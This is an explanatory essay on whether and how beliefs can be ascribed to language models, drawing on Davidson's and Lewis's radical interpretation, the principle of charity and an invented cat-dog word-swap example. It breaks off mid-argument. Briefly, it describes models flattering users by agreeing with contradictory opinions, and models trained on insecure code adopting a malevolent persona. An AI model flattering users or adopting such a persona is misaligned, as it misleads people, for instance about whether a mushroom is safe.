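# Grounds for Ascribing Beliefs to Language Models: Charity, Causal Interaction and Contact Through Text

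## What is being asked when we ask what a language model believes

A large language model, such as ChatGPT or Claude, is a computer system that learns from an enormous body of text and then produces text one small piece at a time. Users and researchers often describe these systems in the words they use for each other. They say, for example, that the assistant thinks the meeting is on Tuesday, knows that Paris is in France, or wrongly believes that a file is missing. The question of whether such descriptions are justified, and on what evidence, belongs to the philosophy of mind and is older than language models. In the 1970s the American philosophers Donald Davidson and David Lewis asked how someone who starts out knowing nothing of a stranger's language or opinions could work out both. Much of the present debate about language models reuses their answers.

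### Belief and its relatives

Philosophers use "belief" for the attitude of taking something to be the case. Believing that there is a mug on the desk counts, and no reflection is required. The object of a belief is a proposition, which is roughly what a sentence expresses, so "snow is white" and "Schnee ist weiss" express the same one. Belief is therefore a *propositional attitude*, a state directed at something that can be true or false. Desire, hope, fear and doubt are also propositional attitudes, and people can hold different attitudes toward the same proposition.

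The difference between attitudes matters a good deal for an AI system. The philosopher David Chalmers (2025) points out in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* that a system that believes a war has broken out is in a very different state from one whose goal is war. We can also find that a system is processing the concepts *kill* and *humans* without knowing whether it represents "kill humans" or "don't kill humans".

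Belief also comes in degrees. Someone whose *credence* in rain today is 0.25 gives rain a one in four chance. A person can also hold a belief without using it. In an example from the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, Eve believes that birds are cute. While she watches a sparrow take a dust bath, the belief is active, or "occurrent"; the rest of the time it is a standing belief, which she could call up. Chalmers suggests that in neural networks, active attitudes would lie in the *activations*, the numbers a network computes while it handles a particular input, and standing attitudes in the *weights*, the numbers set by training.

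### How a language model is made and used

A neural network consists of layers of simple units, with a numerical weight on each connection between them. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, describe how developers turn one into a chatbot. The network works on *tokens*, which are words or parts of words. In *pretraining* it receives a sequence of tokens and assigns a probability to every possible next one:

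P(tokenᵢ | token₁, token₂, …, tokenᵢ₋₁)

Given "To be or not to", a good model puts most of the probability on "be". A training algorithm measures the error in each prediction, adjusts the weights slightly to reduce it, and repeats this over a corpus of web pages, books and code that often contains trillions of words. To generate text, a program picks a token according to the probabilities, adds it to the sequence, and runs the network again on the longer sequence.

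Pretraining produces a *base model*, which continues text plausibly but does not reliably follow instructions or hold a conversation. Developers then *fine-tune* it by training it further on sample prompts with good responses. After that, they collect human rankings of its answers and train it towards the ones people prefer, usually by *reinforcement learning*, which makes high-scoring outputs more probable. The most advanced models also learn to write out a "chain of thought" before they answer. Developers can score these chains and use the scores for more reinforcement learning, which has brought large gains in mathematics and similar tasks.

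A model's training objective shapes it but doesn't determine what it comes to do as a result, and the later stages of training also reward things other than prediction. Millière and Buckner call it the redescription fallacy to conclude that a system trained to predict tokens does nothing else, and so can't believe anything. The opposite mistake is to read the model's token probabilities as its credences. Asked for the capital of Australia, a model might put 0.7 on "Canberra" and 0.2 on "The", even though both continuations end up giving the same answer. The philosophers Keeling and Street, whose work Millière and Buckner survey, regard the step from token probabilities to credences in propositions as an intractable "bridging problem".

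In a chat product, the program adds each of the user's messages to a running transcript, and the model continues that transcript in the role of an assistant. The weights do not change during the conversation, so they match standing beliefs only roughly. Suppose a user mentions a nut allergy at the start of a long conversation and the model takes account of it an hour later. The information was held in the transcript and in the intermediate results that the network keeps for each earlier token and uses when it processes a new one. It was never in the weights, and for most of the hour nothing was using it.

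By late 2026 the systems people use do much more than exchange text. Shevlin (2026), in *Three frameworks for AI mentality*, notes that ChatGPT and Claude analyse images and video, search the web and send requests to other software. Developers also build *agents*, which combine a model with tools and databases to pursue a task over many steps. The AI researcher Murray Shanahan has long urged caution about applying words like "belief" to language models. Nobody can usefully ask a simple text-only chatbot, for example, whether the pot is full of water. But Shanahan (2024), in *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"*, allows that the need for caution gradually lessens as developers give systems vision and other capabilities, because we ordinarily talk about beliefs to explain creatures that find things out by interacting with the world.

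### Evidence for a belief, and what makes it a belief

When we ask about the grounds for ascribing a belief, we may be asking what is good evidence that a system believes that p, or what about the system makes it true that it believes that p. The two questions are easily confused. A doctor may diagnose measles from a rash, but what makes the illness measles is a virus, which a patient can have before any rash appears. Similarly, someone who says that a chatbot's fluent answers prove nothing needs a different reply depending on what they mean. They might mean that the answers are weak evidence of some inner state, or that answers, however many and however good, are the wrong sort of thing for belief to consist in.

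*Representationalism* is one account of what makes it true that someone believes something, and probably most philosophers of mind accept some version of it. On this view, to believe that p is to have an internal state that represents p and plays the right role. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006), Kai reads that garden snails are hermaphrodites, forgets about it for days, then sees a video about molluscs and tells his daughter the fact. Kai stored a representation of the fact, the video called it up, and it helped to cause the remark. To count as a belief, a stored representation must also be available for drawing conclusions and for working out how to get what one wants.

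*Interpretationism* is the main rival. As Lederman and Mahowald (2024) define it in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, a system has beliefs and desires if and only if its behaviour is well explained by the hypothesis that it has them. They trace the view to Davidson and to Daniel Dennett, who called the practice of predicting a system by treating it as a rational agent "the intentional stance". A good explanation, in their sense, does well overall on

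- accuracy, meaning that its predictions mostly come true;
- power, meaning that it makes predictions across a wide range of independently specified circumstances;
- tractability, meaning that the predictions are easy to derive.

Interpretationists ascribe beliefs and desires to a system when doing so predicts its behavior better than any other usable description. If a woman buys coffee, "she wants coffee and believes they sell it here" is easy to use and also predicts that she won't want a sixth cup. Atomic physics would in principle predict her behavior more accurately, but nobody could do the calculation. Saying that an apple falls because it wants to reach the ground has no predictive power, because we have no independent way to know when the apple wants this. An observer's impression is not enough to justify ascribing beliefs. ELIZA, a chatbot from the 1960s, might fool someone for an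 hour, but describing it as a table of canned responses predicts its blunders better, so on this view it has no beliefs. The view does not require consciousness or a particular inner part that corresponds to a particular belief. Critics reply that this test attributes beliefs to too many things.

The two views differ on the case of Rudolfo, also from the Stanford entry. Rudolfo is an alien of unknown construction who arrives by spacecraft and becomes a tax lawyer, a football fan and a Democratic Party activist. Many people find it natural to say that he believes a field goal is worth three points, whatever is going on inside his head. A strict representationalist would first need to know the facts about his internal workings. The views differ in a similar way over the user who mentions her nut allergy. If the model later leaves the almonds out of a recipe, an interpretationist may be satisfied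 that something there believed she was allergic. As Beckmann and Butlin (2026) observe in *Where is the Mind?*, a representationalist may agree, but will also look for a representation with that content that plays a role in the processing.

On the interpretationist view, patterns in a system's behaviour are both the evidence for its beliefs and what makes it have them. But an observer sees only a few hundred answers, while what the system believes depends on everything it would do, including in situations nobody has tried.

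### Solving for Karl

Lewis (1974), in *Radical Interpretation*, gave the question about what makes it so its classic form. Imagine that we know everything there is to know about a man called Karl as a physical system: how he moves, what light and sound reach him, the charge on every particle in him, his whole physical history, and what would have happened had things gone differently. Lewis called all this P. We know nothing yet of Karl's mind or his language. The problem of *radical interpretation* is then: given P, solve for the rest. The rest comprises

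- Ao, Karl's beliefs and desires as expressed in our language;
- Ak, his beliefs and desires as expressed in his own;
- M, the meanings of his sentences, above all the conditions under which they are true.

Lewis used the all-knowing interpreter to dramatise the question "how do the facts determine these facts?" He was not asking how anyone could find out about Karl, and nobody could carry out the interpreter's task. His answer was that common sense contains a theory of persons, which relates beliefs, desires and meanings to each other, to what people perceive and to what they do. On this view, something counts as Karl's system of beliefs, desires and meanings if it fits that theory well enough, given P. This makes Lewis an interpretationist, though he gave his interpreter far more than behaviour to go on.

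Lewis listed six constraints that a solution should meet, more or less. One is a *principle of charity*, on which Karl believes roughly what he ought to believe given his evidence. Another requires that Karl's attitudes give him good reasons for what he does. Lewis wanted to spell this out with decision theory. In the version he cited, Richard Jeffrey's, the action a that Karl actually takes should be one with the highest expected utility,

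EU(a) = Σₛ C(s | a) · U(s, a),

where C gives Karl's credence in each possible outcome s if he does a, and U measures how much he wants it. The remaining four constraints concern language. A finite set of rules should generate the meanings of Karl's sentences. He and his usual partners in conversation should by and large be trying to speak truly. His beliefs should normally show in what he is disposed to say, unless he has some reason to hide them. And he should have the same beliefs whether we write them down in his language or in ours.

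This last constraint still matters when a language model writes English, because we can't assume that its sentences mean what ours do. Lewis wrote that Karl's language might turn out to be the same as ours, but that whether it does is part of what we want to find out. If a chatbot outputs "I remember our last conversation" when it has no record of one, it may have a false belief about its past, or the sentence may not mean what it would mean if one of us said it.

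Davidson gave the interpreter much less to work with. *Belief and the Basis of Meaning* (1974) rules out evidence that includes detailed information about the speaker's beliefs and intentions, so the interpreter has to work out meanings and beliefs together. This is hard because different combinations of meaning and belief can fit the same evidence. If a speaker assents to a sentence whenever it is raining, the sentence may mean that it is raining, but it could equally mean that it is snowing, with the speaker badly confused about the weather. Davidson used charity to choose between such interpretations. Lewis treated Davidson's problem as the part of his own in which the interpreter already knows which sentences Karl holds true and has to find out what they mean and what he thereby believes. Chalmers says that Davidson's interpreter has only behaviour to go on.

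Chalmers proposes a third version for AI systems, *computational interpretation*, in which one works out a system's propositional attitudes from the computational facts about it and relevant facts about its surroundings. A neural network's computational facts include its structure, weights, activations, inputs, outputs and history. The long-term aim is what he calls "thought logging", a running record of what a system believes and wants. A log for a chess program might show the goal of winning, then a judgment with credence 0.8 that a certain queen move will win, then the goal of making that move.

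Nobody will ever have P, the full physical facts, for a human being, but the developers of a language model have something close to the full computational facts about it. They lack the rest of Lewis's apparatus. As Chalmers admits, there is no complete theory of what gives an internal state its content, and without one we cannot work out what a model believes from a full list of its activations. Even with such a theory, more than one assignment of meanings and beliefs could fit the facts equally well. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation* traces back to W. V. Quine a tradition in which no single assignment is correct. Lewis allowed for this, holding that where the physical facts do not settle what a person believes, nothing else does.

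Lewis later called his original statement "unduly individualistic" in *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"* (1983). Asking about Karl alone would be right if Karl were a unique being, but there are others of his kind. It is not at all clear who the others of a language model's kind would be. They might be other models, other copies of the same model, or even the people whose writing it learned from.

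### Quasi-belief

Many questions about language models do not depend on who is right about the nature of belief. A programmer may want to know whether an assistant takes a database to be a test copy or the live one, because it may delete things from a test copy but not from the live one. To keep such questions separate from the argument about whether machines have minds, Chalmers introduces the term *quasi-belief* in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*. A system has a quasi-belief that p if its behaviour can be interpreted, under a suitable scheme, as that of something that believes p. Interpretationists define belief itself this way, but Chalmers uses the definition only to stipulate what the new term means, without claiming that real belief amounts to the same thing.

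To say that a model quasi-believes something leaves open whether the model also believes it, and an interpretationist will say that it does. The term applies only if the system's behaviour is coherent enough to be interpreted, and people disagree about how coherent it is. Goldstein and Levinstein (2024), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, treat the stability of a model's outputs as the crucial issue and reach only a tentative verdict. The way models behave in games suggests the rich plans of action that belief and desire require, but the data do not settle the question.

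Shevlin would go further than a stipulation. He distinguishes "deep" psychological concepts such as nausea, which depend on how a particular kind of body works, from "shallow" ones such as belief and desire, which depend little on what a thing is made of. If he is right about belief, the difference between quasi-belief and belief may be small, though for representationalists it could still be large.

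### Who or what would hold the belief

"The model believes that p" also leaves it unclear what "the model" is. Chalmers, as Beckmann and Butlin report, argues against identifying it with the trained network (its architecture and weights), because a model in this sense is an abstract function, doesn't change during a conversation, and behaves very differently in different contexts. A particular piece of hardware is no better a candidate, because successive steps of one conversation may run in New York, Texas and California, and one chip may be handling many conversations at once.

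This leads many writers to choose the *virtual instance*, the model as it runs in a single conversation, wherever the computing happens. Chalmers prefers the *thread*, which can continue when the model changes partway through, as when a service passes a hard question to a slower reasoning model. The philosopher Jonathan Birch rejects all of these candidates. He thinks that only the transcript and the similarity of the weights connect one step of a conversation to the next, that this is too little to make a lasting subject, and that the person we seem to be talking to is an illusion.

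Beckmann and Butlin reply that the network passes much more than words from step to step. In Llama 3 70B, a fairly small model by current standards, the prediction made at the 101st token draws on 64,000 channels from earlier positions (8 attention heads × 80 layers × 100 positions), each carrying a signal of 128 numbers. This may not persuade Birch. Anyone with the transcript and the weights could recompute all those signals, so he could say that they add nothing to the two connections he already counted.

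Another candidate is the character. Developers deliberately give assistants a fairly steady voice, though the same network can play a pirate or a villain on request. *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations* (2026) defends "realism about characters", the view that we are talking to the character and that it is at least intelligible as a minded entity. Shevlin questions the more deflationary view that all this is role-play. An actor's character seems angry because a real actor intends to portray anger. If a language model has no intentions, something else has to explain why treating it as a character predicts its behaviour so well. Beckmann and Butlin take characters seriously for different reasons. Researchers have found directions in a network's activations that correspond to character traits, and narrow training on insecure code can make a model adopt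 a broadly malevolent persona across unrelated topics. Beckmann and Butlin consider three candidates still open: the virtual instance, a persona within one conversation, and a persona that the model carries across many conversations.

What we take the believer to be affects how we interpret the evidence. Suppose a network says the Earth is round when speaking as the assistant in one conversation, and flat when playing a flat-earther in another. The trained network looks badly inconsistent if it is the believer, but if the believers are characters, two of them disagree, which is not odd. As interpretationists, Goldstein and Lederman would pick whichever entity we can predict with a coherent and fairly simple set of beliefs and desires, without dividing the system too finely. Beckmann and Butlin suspect that no single answer will prove clearly correct. But anyone testing whether a language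 model's beliefs are consistent must first decide which answers to count as coming from the same believer.

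## Evidence from what a speaker says: Davidson's argument for charity

Most people who say what a chatbot believes are going by its answers. Davidson argued that an interpreter could learn nothing about a human speaker from this kind of evidence unless she assumed the speaker was right about most things.

In *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme*, Davidson (1974) imagines that a ketch sails by and your companion says, "Look at that handsome yawl." Ketches and yawls are both two-masted sailing boats, and they differ mainly in where the smaller mast stands. Your companion may have mistaken one for the other. But if he has good eyesight and a clear view, he more likely uses "yawl" for what you call a ketch, and has made no mistake about the boat. His words fit either explanation, and we choose the one that leaves him with more sensible beliefs, usually without noticing that we have chosen.

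### The argument in steps

You and your companion already agree on what most words mean. Davidson's argument is about what an interpreter has to do in radical interpretation, where she starts with no such agreement.

1. Her evidence is which sentences the speaker holds true, and in what circumstances. We can often tell that someone accepts a sentence without knowing what it means, so this evidence doesn't presuppose the answers she is looking for.
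2. A speaker holds a sentence true partly because of what it means to him and partly because of what he believes. The evidence shows only the combined effect.
3. She can't settle either of these first, as with the sentence that might be about rain or snow, so she has to solve for both together.
4. She can do this if she holds belief steady. She assumes that he mostly believes what she herself takes to be true, and reads his sentences as true in the circumstances in which he holds them true.
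5. She then corrects this first attempt, and ascribes some false beliefs where they make better sense of him. But she can identify a false belief only against a background of true ones.
6. So any speaker whom someone could interpret has mostly true beliefs.

Ellis's *The Relevance of Radical Interpretation* traces the idea behind step 4 to the Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey, who faced a similar problem in explaining choices. Whether someone takes a bet depends on how likely she thinks she is to win and how much she wants the prize. Ramsey found a way to hold one factor fixed while solving for the other.

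In *Radical interpretation, scepticism, and the possibility of shared error*, Thorpe (2017) follows an interpreter through step 4. The interpreter notices that a speaker usually assents to "lá se vai um gato" when a cat appears. She takes the sentence to express something he believes, and to be true if and only if there is a cat around. Once she has interpreted enough sentences like this, she can start to work out what the individual words contribute, and so interpret sentences with no such obvious prompt.

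Having to interpret words as well as whole sentences rules out many bad theories. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Davidson* considers a theory on which the German sentence "Schnee ist weiss" is true if and only if grass is green. The theory gives the sentence the right truth value, since snow is white and grass is green. But to do so it has to connect "Schnee" with grass, so when a German speaker points at snow and says "Das ist Schnee!", the theory wrongly counts the remark as false.

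An ordinary mistake illustrates step 5. If someone tells you that whales are fish, you can take this as a false belief about whales because you assume he also thinks they are large, live in the sea and come up to breathe. If he thought whales were small and grew on trees, you would wonder what he meant by the word instead of concluding that he was wrong about whales. Ellis quotes Davidson's remark that "Error is what gives belief its point". If everyone held only true sentences true, an interpreter could go straight from people's words to the facts. She needs the idea of belief because people sometimes hold false sentences true.

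Davidson's interpreter starts with a list of the sentences a speaker holds true. Byrne points out in *Interpretivism* that holding a sentence true is itself a state of mind, so the interpreter already knows something about the speaker's mind. Byrne thinks Davidson ought to have started with sounds, movements and circumstances alone, given his view that meaning must be open to public observation. Starting with sentences held true rarely causes trouble with people, because we are fairly good at recognising sincere assent, but it causes a lot with language models.

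### Coherence and correspondence

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes two assumptions that Davidson's "charity" has an interpreter make about a speaker. The first, *coherence*, is that the speaker's beliefs largely fit together and that he reasons more or less logically. The second, *correspondence*, is that he believes roughly what the interpreter would believe in his position.

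Davidson makes both assumptions because he thinks interpretation requires them, not out of kindness to the speaker. If someone asserts sentences and their negations at random, he thinks there is nothing to interpret. Correspondence applies most strongly to remarks prompted by something in plain view, such as "there goes a rabbit". It applies much less to opinions about tax policy or the afterlife, where a reasonable person could disagree with the interpreter for many reasons.

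Coherence alone doesn't narrow down a speaker's beliefs enough for an interpreter to do without correspondence. As Thorpe notes, an interpreter could give the same speaker many systems of belief, each coherent but incompatible with the others. McGinn, in *Radical interpretation and epistemology*, proposes another way to narrow them down, which is to work out what perceptual experiences the speaker is having before ascribing beliefs and meanings. If a speaker is looking at a very good hologram of a cat, we could then credit him with the belief that there is a cat in front of him without assuming that the belief is true.

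Thorpe's objection to this kind of approach is that an interpreter can see a cat but not anyone's experience of it, and that it is hard to know how things seem to a speaker before understanding what he says. This is a real difficulty, but perhaps a smaller one than Thorpe suggests, because before a person speaks we can tell a good deal about what he can see from where he is standing and which way he is facing.

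Davidson sometimes describes charity as maximising agreement, which is misleading, according to the encyclopedia. Suppose a trusted friend has just told the speaker that the shop is shut. An interpreter who knows this should ascribe to the speaker the belief that it is shut, even if she can see that it is open. In *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme*, Davidson writes of optimising agreement and allows for errors that we can explain. So an interpreter can't simply choose the reading that gives the speaker the most true beliefs.

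### From assumed agreement to actual truth

Step 6 doesn't obviously follow from the first five steps, because they concern what an interpreter has to assume, while step 6 concerns what speakers' beliefs are like. A historian may have to assume that most of the documents in an archive are genuine before she can start, but that doesn't make them genuine.

The philosopher Barry Stroud objected that an interpreter who follows Davidson's method ends up with a speaker who largely agrees with her, but both of them might be wrong. Thorpe illustrates this with two brains in vats, wired together so that they share one hallucination. Each takes the other to believe that they have hands and that the sun is shining. They agree about nearly everything, but almost all of their shared beliefs are false.

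Davidson seems to have replied with the *omniscient interpreter*, an imagined person who knows everything about the world, including what would cause a given speaker to assent to each of his sentences. She uses the same method as any other interpreter, so she finds that the speaker mostly agrees with her. Since all her beliefs are true, most of his must be true too.

Critics of Davidson's omniscient interpreter argument object that the same reasoning supports the opposite conclusion. They imagine an "omni-ignorant" interpreter, whose beliefs are all false. If she can also interpret any speaker by finding agreement, then most of what every speaker believes is false. To explain why the omniscient interpreter is possible and the omni-ignorant one isn't, we would already need to know that people can't be massively mistaken, which is what Davidson was trying to show. Thorpe concedes that the argument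 fails, and repeats a report that Davidson said he wished he had never mentioned the omniscient interpreter.

Thorpe thinks that Davidson never needed it. On his reading, Davidson requires the interpreter to find beliefs that are true, not just beliefs she agrees with. She is trying to explain a fact about the speaker, for instance that cats cause him to say "lá se vai um gato". If she is wrong about what causes him to say it, she hasn't explained this fact, just as someone with false beliefs about what happened yesterday can't explain yesterday's events. She has to rely on her own view of the world, but she succeeds only if that view is right. This rules out the omni-ignorant interpreter. It also avoids a contradiction, because if agreement were enough, the omniscient interpreter could correctly conclude that a speaker believes he has hands, and the omni-ignorant one could correctly conclude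 that he doesn't believe this.

This argument is better, but it now relies mostly on what causes the speaker to say what he does. His beliefs about his surroundings come out mostly true because the interpreter has to match his sentences to whatever really prompts them. The argument also needs the interpretationist premise that a fully informed interpreter could find out everything there is to what a speaker believes. Ellis looked for Davidson's justification of this premise and found very little that didn't already rely on the importance of interpretation. In an early paper Davidson held that we engage in radical interpretation whenever we understand anyone, which would at least explain why it matters so much, but he later gave up that view. A representationalist can therefore accept steps 1 to 5 as good advice for interpreters and reject step 6.

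McGinn's objection is a *reductio*, an argument that a view must be false because it leads to something absurd. McGinn argues that if interpretation had to be charitable, sceptical worries about whether there is an external world, or whether other people have minds, would not arise. But they plainly do arise, so interpretation doesn't have to be charitable.

Davidson would have accepted much of the first half of this. Eelink (2014), in *Davidson on belief, truth, and the sceptic*, quotes a later comment in which Davidson denies having set out to refute the sceptic. He had wanted to give a correct account of how people communicate, and thought that anyone who accepted it could "tell the sceptic to get lost". His conclusion is also weaker than it first sounds, because he allows that any particular belief may be false. Thorpe observes that it is also compatible with a brain in a vat having mostly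 true beliefs about its actual surroundings, or having no beliefs at all.

The reductio is persuasive to the extent that we are more confident that the sceptic's scenario makes sense than that Davidson is right about belief. Most people find it easy to imagine being thoroughly deceived and have no firm opinion about what an ideal interpreter could discover, so McGinn probably has the stronger argument. But the reductio mainly threatens the claim that charity is built into the nature of belief, and it gives us much less reason to doubt that your companion on the shore was talking about a ketch.

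### A speaker who already seems to speak English

With a chatbot, people usually do the reverse of step 4. They hold meaning fixed, by assuming that its English is ordinary English, and infer its beliefs from what it writes. This is mostly sensible. The model learned from our sentences, so we have good reason to expect its words to be related to one another much as ours are.

But Lewis's warning about Karl's language still applies, since a speaker can use familiar words in unfamiliar ways. Davidson imagined being a Minister of Scientific Language who wanted people to talk about bodily processes instead of emotions and thoughts. A citizen might learn the new words but use them exactly as he had used the old ones, and the Minister couldn't tell from the vocabulary alone whether anything had changed.

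Step 1 is a bigger problem. Davidson's interpreter knows which sentences the speaker holds true, but we can't assume that a model holds true the sentences it outputs. It may give different answers to two wordings of the same question, play a character such as the flat-earther, or drop a correct answer because the user seems to disagree. People do all these things too, but we can usually tell when they are joking, acting or being polite. The interpreter of a language model has to work out whether the system was asserting anything, in addition to what the sentence means and what the system believes.

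Flattery is especially awkward for charity. Suppose one user thinks a certain mushroom is edible, another thinks it is poisonous, and each says so before asking about it. A flattering model agrees with both, and each user concludes from the agreement that the model knows about mushrooms. At least one of them is in the position of the omni-ignorant interpreter. Developers who train a model on human rankings may be encouraging it to agree with both.

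Thorpe's version of the argument handles this better than counting agreements does, because the interpreter looks for the causes of what the model says. The model's verdict on the mushroom depends on the user's opinion and not on the mushroom, so it is poor evidence that the model believes anything true about the mushroom. An interpreter can ask the same question in several ways without hinting at the answer she expects, and count only the sentences the model produces consistently. This gives her evidence closer to Davidson's starting point, though the model could also repeat a sentence because its developers trained it to.

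### An invented example: the swapped animals

Suppose a developer takes ordinary English text, swaps the words "cat" and "dog" and their plurals wherever they occur, and trains a language model on the result. Every other word, including "kitten" and "purr", stays the same. An interpreter who doesn't know about the swap collects ten sentences that the model produces consistently, however she phrases her questions.

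She considers two readings of the model's words. On the ordinary reading, they mean what ours do. On the swapped reading, "dog" means *cat* and "cat" means *dog*.

| The model's sentence | Ordinary reading | Swapped reading |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Dogs often purr when someone strokes them. | False | True |
| 2. Cats often bark at strangers. | False | True |
| 3. A kitten is a young dog. | False | True |
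| 4. The wolf is the closest wild relative of the cat. | False | True |
| 5. Most dogs can draw in their claws. | False | True |
| 6. People tamed cats before they tamed dogs. | False | True |
| 7. Cats and dogs are mammals. | True | True |
| 8. Many families keep a cat or a dog. | True | True |
| 9. Dogs always land on their feet. | False | False |
| 10. Adult dogs have more teeth than adult cats. | True | False |
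| **True sentences** | **3 of 10** | **8 of 10** |

An interpreter who follows charity picks the swapped reading. She concludes that the model believes, as we do, that cats purr and dogs bark, but uses two words the wrong way round. As in Davidson's yawl example, the ordinary reading would attribute an elaborate set of mistakes to the model, here about two familiar animals, and she can avoid all of them by reinterpreting two words.

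The swapped reading still leaves the model with two false beliefs. The error in sentence 9 is easy to explain, because people often say that cats always land on their feet, and the model would have learned this from them but used its own word for cats. Sentence 10 is a factual error, since adult dogs normally have 42 teeth and adult cats 30. The interpreter could make sentence 10 true by deciding that "more" means *fewer* in the model's language, but she would then misinterpret everything else it says about quantities, so she does better to accept that it is wrong about teeth.

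Coherence did not decide between the two readings. If we exchange two words throughout a consistent set of sentences, the set stays consistent and every valid inference stays valid. So the ordinary reading gives us a coherent believer who thinks that dogs purr. The interpreter could reject that reading only because she knew that cats purr and dogs bark. If she had believed the reverse, the same method would have led her to the ordinary reading.

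Which reading is right matters in practice. If a user asks how often to walk her dog, the model may reply that dogs don't need walks. This is bad advice on either reading, but on the swapped reading the model has a true belief about cats and has misunderstood the question. The developer should then fix its vocabulary rather than its beliefs about animals.

The interpreter's evidence was more limited than the kind Davidson started from. All ten sentences are what Quine called standing sentences, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy contrasts with occasion sentences such as "it's raining", whose truth changes with the circumstances. Davidson's interpreter would also want to know what the model says when a cat walks past, but she can't get that evidence from a model that handles only text. The interpreter in the example also compared only two readings, and a more ingenious reassignment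 of words might score as well as the swapped one.

A high score also can't show that the model has any beliefs to interpret. A printed encyclopedia with the same two words swapped would probably do better than the model, since its editors would have checked the claim about teeth, but nobody would conclude that it believes anything. Thorpe traces Davidson's charity to the more basic demand that an interpretation should help explain a speaker's behaviour, including what he says, as the actions of a rational creature. An encyclopedia has no behaviour to explain, because it doesn't act. If we have other grounds for thinking that the model has beliefs about cats, the ten sentences are good evidence of what those beliefs are.

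## Must the best interpretation make most beliefs true?

The interpreter in the swapped-animals example chose the reading on which most of the model's sentences came out true. That reading also made the model's opinions reasonable and similar to ours, so a rule based on either of those features would have led her to it too. To see which of the three features matters, we need cases in which they lead to different readings. Most of the cases below involve people who are unlucky or badly informed, and the last involves a model that learned from false text.

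### Counting truths

N. L. Wilson named the principle of charity in 1959, using an example that Siantonas (2023) goes through in detail in *Knowledge and Content*. Charles uses the name "Caesar" in five sentences. He says that Caesar conquered Gaul, crossed the Rubicon, was murdered on the Ides of March, was fond of a Latin construction called the ablative absolute, and was married to Boudica. We understand all his other words. To find out whom he means by "Caesar", we pick the person, out of everyone who has ever lived, who makes the most of these sentences true. Julius Caesar makes four of them true and Boudica's husband only one, so Charles is talking about Julius Caesar and is wrong about the marriage.

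Wilson didn't defend the rule directly. Siantonas suggests on his behalf that words get their meaning from how people use them, so a name should stand for whatever best fits its use. But the rule ignores how Charles formed his opinions. He might once have memorised eight sentences about Caesar, half of them false, and then happened to forget most of the false ones. An interpreter who follows Wilson counts the truths that remain, regardless of how Charles came to hold them.

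Jackman (2003), in *Charity, Self Interpretation, and Belief*, discusses several apparent counterexamples. A pedestrian feels water dripping from an air conditioner and says "It's raining". He has surely just made a mistake, though we could make his statement true by deciding that his word "rain" covers such drips. Tyler Burge imagined a man who thinks he has arthritis in his thigh, although arthritis affects only joints. Most of us would say that he has a false belief about arthritis, even though all his beliefs would be true if his word stood for a wider group of ailments, which Jackman calls "tharthritis". Saul Kripke argued that we could be talking about the logician Kurt Gödel even if everything we believed about Gödel were false of him and true of somebody else.

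Jackman defends Wilson by giving some beliefs more weight than others. One belief outweighs another if the speaker would keep it and drop the other on learning that one of the two was false. When the pedestrian finds out about the air conditioner, he will take back "It's raining" but still think that rain falls from clouds. So we should interpret "rain" in a way that makes his belief about clouds true and his remark false. The same approach may work for Gödel, if we would sooner give up everything we had heard about him than the assumption that we mean the same man as the people who taught us the name. Weighting beliefs is clearly better than simply counting them. It also makes the interpretation depend on how the speaker would respond to new information, which we can't learn from a list of the sentences he now accepts.

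Davidson didn't simply count true beliefs either, since he allowed for errors that we can explain. But he relied on truth enough to doubt that anyone had ever believed the earth was flat. He thought that someone so wrong about the earth might not be thinking about the earth at all. Siantonas replies that Aristotle argued against people who did believe it, including Democritus. Before anyone had compared the stars visible from distant places, the belief was not especially unreasonable. This seems right, and it suggests that when we interpret someone, the evidence they had matters more than whether they were correct.

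Timothy Williamson objects that Davidson's principle can also be too generous. Suppose we could interpret the words of a Stone Age language in a way that fitted its grammar and made many of its speakers' sentences express truths of quantum mechanics. This interpretation would score well for truth, but nobody in the Stone Age believed any quantum mechanics. Davidson could answer that his interpreter also looks at when people accept a sentence, and a sentence they accept only when it is raining is unlikely to be about electrons. This answer works less well for sentences that people accept whatever the circumstances.

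### Ceres and the woman by the fountain

Williamson proposes maximising knowledge instead of true belief. In *Fixing Reference by Maximizing Knowledge*, Al-Khalfa quotes the case Williamson uses to support this. Emanuel sees a stranger, Celia, standing some way off, and from her face he guesses her character and life story in detail. He is wrong about all of it, but by coincidence it all fits Elsie, whom he has never seen or heard of. If we maximise truth, we should conclude that Emanuel's "she" refers to Elsie. Williamson calls this "a descriptive theory of reference gone mad".

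The philosophers Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever use a smaller case, in which taking "she" to refer to Ceres gives the speaker three true beliefs, one false one and no knowledge. To fill in the details ourselves, suppose a man looks across a square at a woman standing by a fountain. He can see where she is, and he guesses that she is a dentist, has two brothers and plays the cello. All three guesses happen to be true of Ceres, who is in another city.

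| His belief | If "she" is the woman he sees | If "she" is Ceres |
|---|---|---|
| She is standing by the fountain. | True, and he knows it | False |
| She is a dentist. | False | True by luck |
| She has two brothers. | False | True by luck |
| She plays the cello. | False | True by luck |
| **True beliefs** | **1** | **3** |
| **Knowledge** | **1** | **0** |

An interpreter who counts true beliefs has to choose Ceres, but one who follows Williamson's rule and counts knowledge chooses the woman by the fountain, which is obviously the right answer. Lucky guesses don't count, because they aren't knowledge. The rule also gives no reason to ascribe beliefs about quantum mechanics to Stone Age people, since they were in no position to know about it. It does imply that our ancestors knew something as soon as they believed anything, but Williamson sees no archaeological evidence against this.

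Al-Khalfa points out that Emanuel's case counts against maximising true belief only if we have to work out his beliefs and meanings together. If we already knew what Emanuel believes, we would know that he has no beliefs about Elsie. Reading "she" as Elsie would then turn his sentences into truths that he doesn't believe, which wouldn't add to his true beliefs. But if we work out beliefs and meanings together, giving "she" a new referent also gives Emanuel new beliefs. Radical interpreters have to work this way, and so does anyone who has only a language model's sentences to go on.

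### When a confused speaker knows a great deal

Al-Khalfa argues that maximising knowledge can also produce wrong interpretations. In a case adapted from Kripke, a speaker meets a butcher called Jones at the market. The next day he sees Smith raking leaves in the distance, takes him for Jones, and accepts the sentence "Jones is raking leaves". On the usual view, "Jones" still refers to the butcher, so the sentence is false.

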